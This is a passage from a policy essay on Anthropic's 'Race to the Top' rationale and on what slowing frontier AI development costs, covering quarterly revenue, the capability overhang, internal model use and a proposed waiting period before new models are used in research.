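In his November essay, Amodei gives a different reason, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A successful company can show that careful practices are possible and push its competitors to copy them. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he says he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

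Amodei admits that a leading developer has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. He now wants everyone to slow down, because AI is overtaking people in one domain after another and mistakes are becoming more dangerous. He still opposes stopping, because he thinks a halt is infeasible, authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, and the benefits of AI are too great to give up.

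Critics question whether a company must be in first place to have influence. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI objected to a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", and that Amodei agreed the company could have handled that better. Amodei writes in his essay that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz sees little reason to accept the extra racing that a company's lead provokes if it can raise standards from second or joint first place.

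### How expensive is it to slow down?

A developer might lose little revenue by slowing down, because most customers make little use of the models they already have. The gap between what models can do and what customers use them for is sometimes called a capability overhang. The median business on Ramp still spends very little on AI, and Amodei thinks revenue could lag years behind capability. A developer could therefore keep growing for some time by connecting today's models to companies' records and teaching their staff to use them. Anthropic's second-quarter results are consistent with this.

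That argument has two problems when applied to a single developer. A customer who has barely begun to use AI can just as easily begin with a rival's model. And most of the money comes from a few heavy users, many of them technology companies that can test a new model within days. The overhang is a better reason to think that the whole industry could slow down cheaply than that one company could do so alone.

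The third quarter shows that rivals matter and that selling the best model doesn't guarantee faster growth. Anthropic had Fable on sale throughout, yet its revenue rose by only about $5 billion, compared with about $7 billion in the second quarter, when it could hardly sell its best models. OpenAI had become much more competitive in the meantime. Mowshowitz mentions several other possible causes, including a summer lull and problems with Fable's data-retention terms. Anthropic also cut prices. With so many changes at once, comparing the two quarters can't isolate what the spring restriction cost.

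A developer can also benefit from a model that it doesn't sell. Calvin complained that Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. If a company keeps a model from customers but lets its researchers use it, it gives up revenue but still gets help developing the next model. Holding back a release therefore sacrifices less than it seems to, and does less to slow the AI race.

Amodei's proposed law would restrict this internal use by barring a developer, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic says it will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day restriction on every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the effect of November's training delay. The longer restriction would delay it by about two months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty,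 but they suggest that a developer loses more progress by waiting to use its newest model for research than by starting one training run late.

That may be why Anthropic is reluctant to go much further alone. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as ruling out slowing down unless the rest of the industry does too, except by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends this position with invented odds. He argues that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, Anthropic would make things worse by dropping out. The argument depends entirely on those two numbers, and people who doubt that Anthropic is so much safer than its competitors will not accept them.

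A law that applied to every American developer would stop them from taking one another's customers during a delay, but it might not stop foreign developers of open-weight models. Those models trail the frontier by about four months on Epoch AI's general index, so a 90-day halt to new releases could let them close most of that gap. Amodei's waiting period is less risky commercially because it would limit only how developers use a new model in their own research, and they could sell it from the first day.
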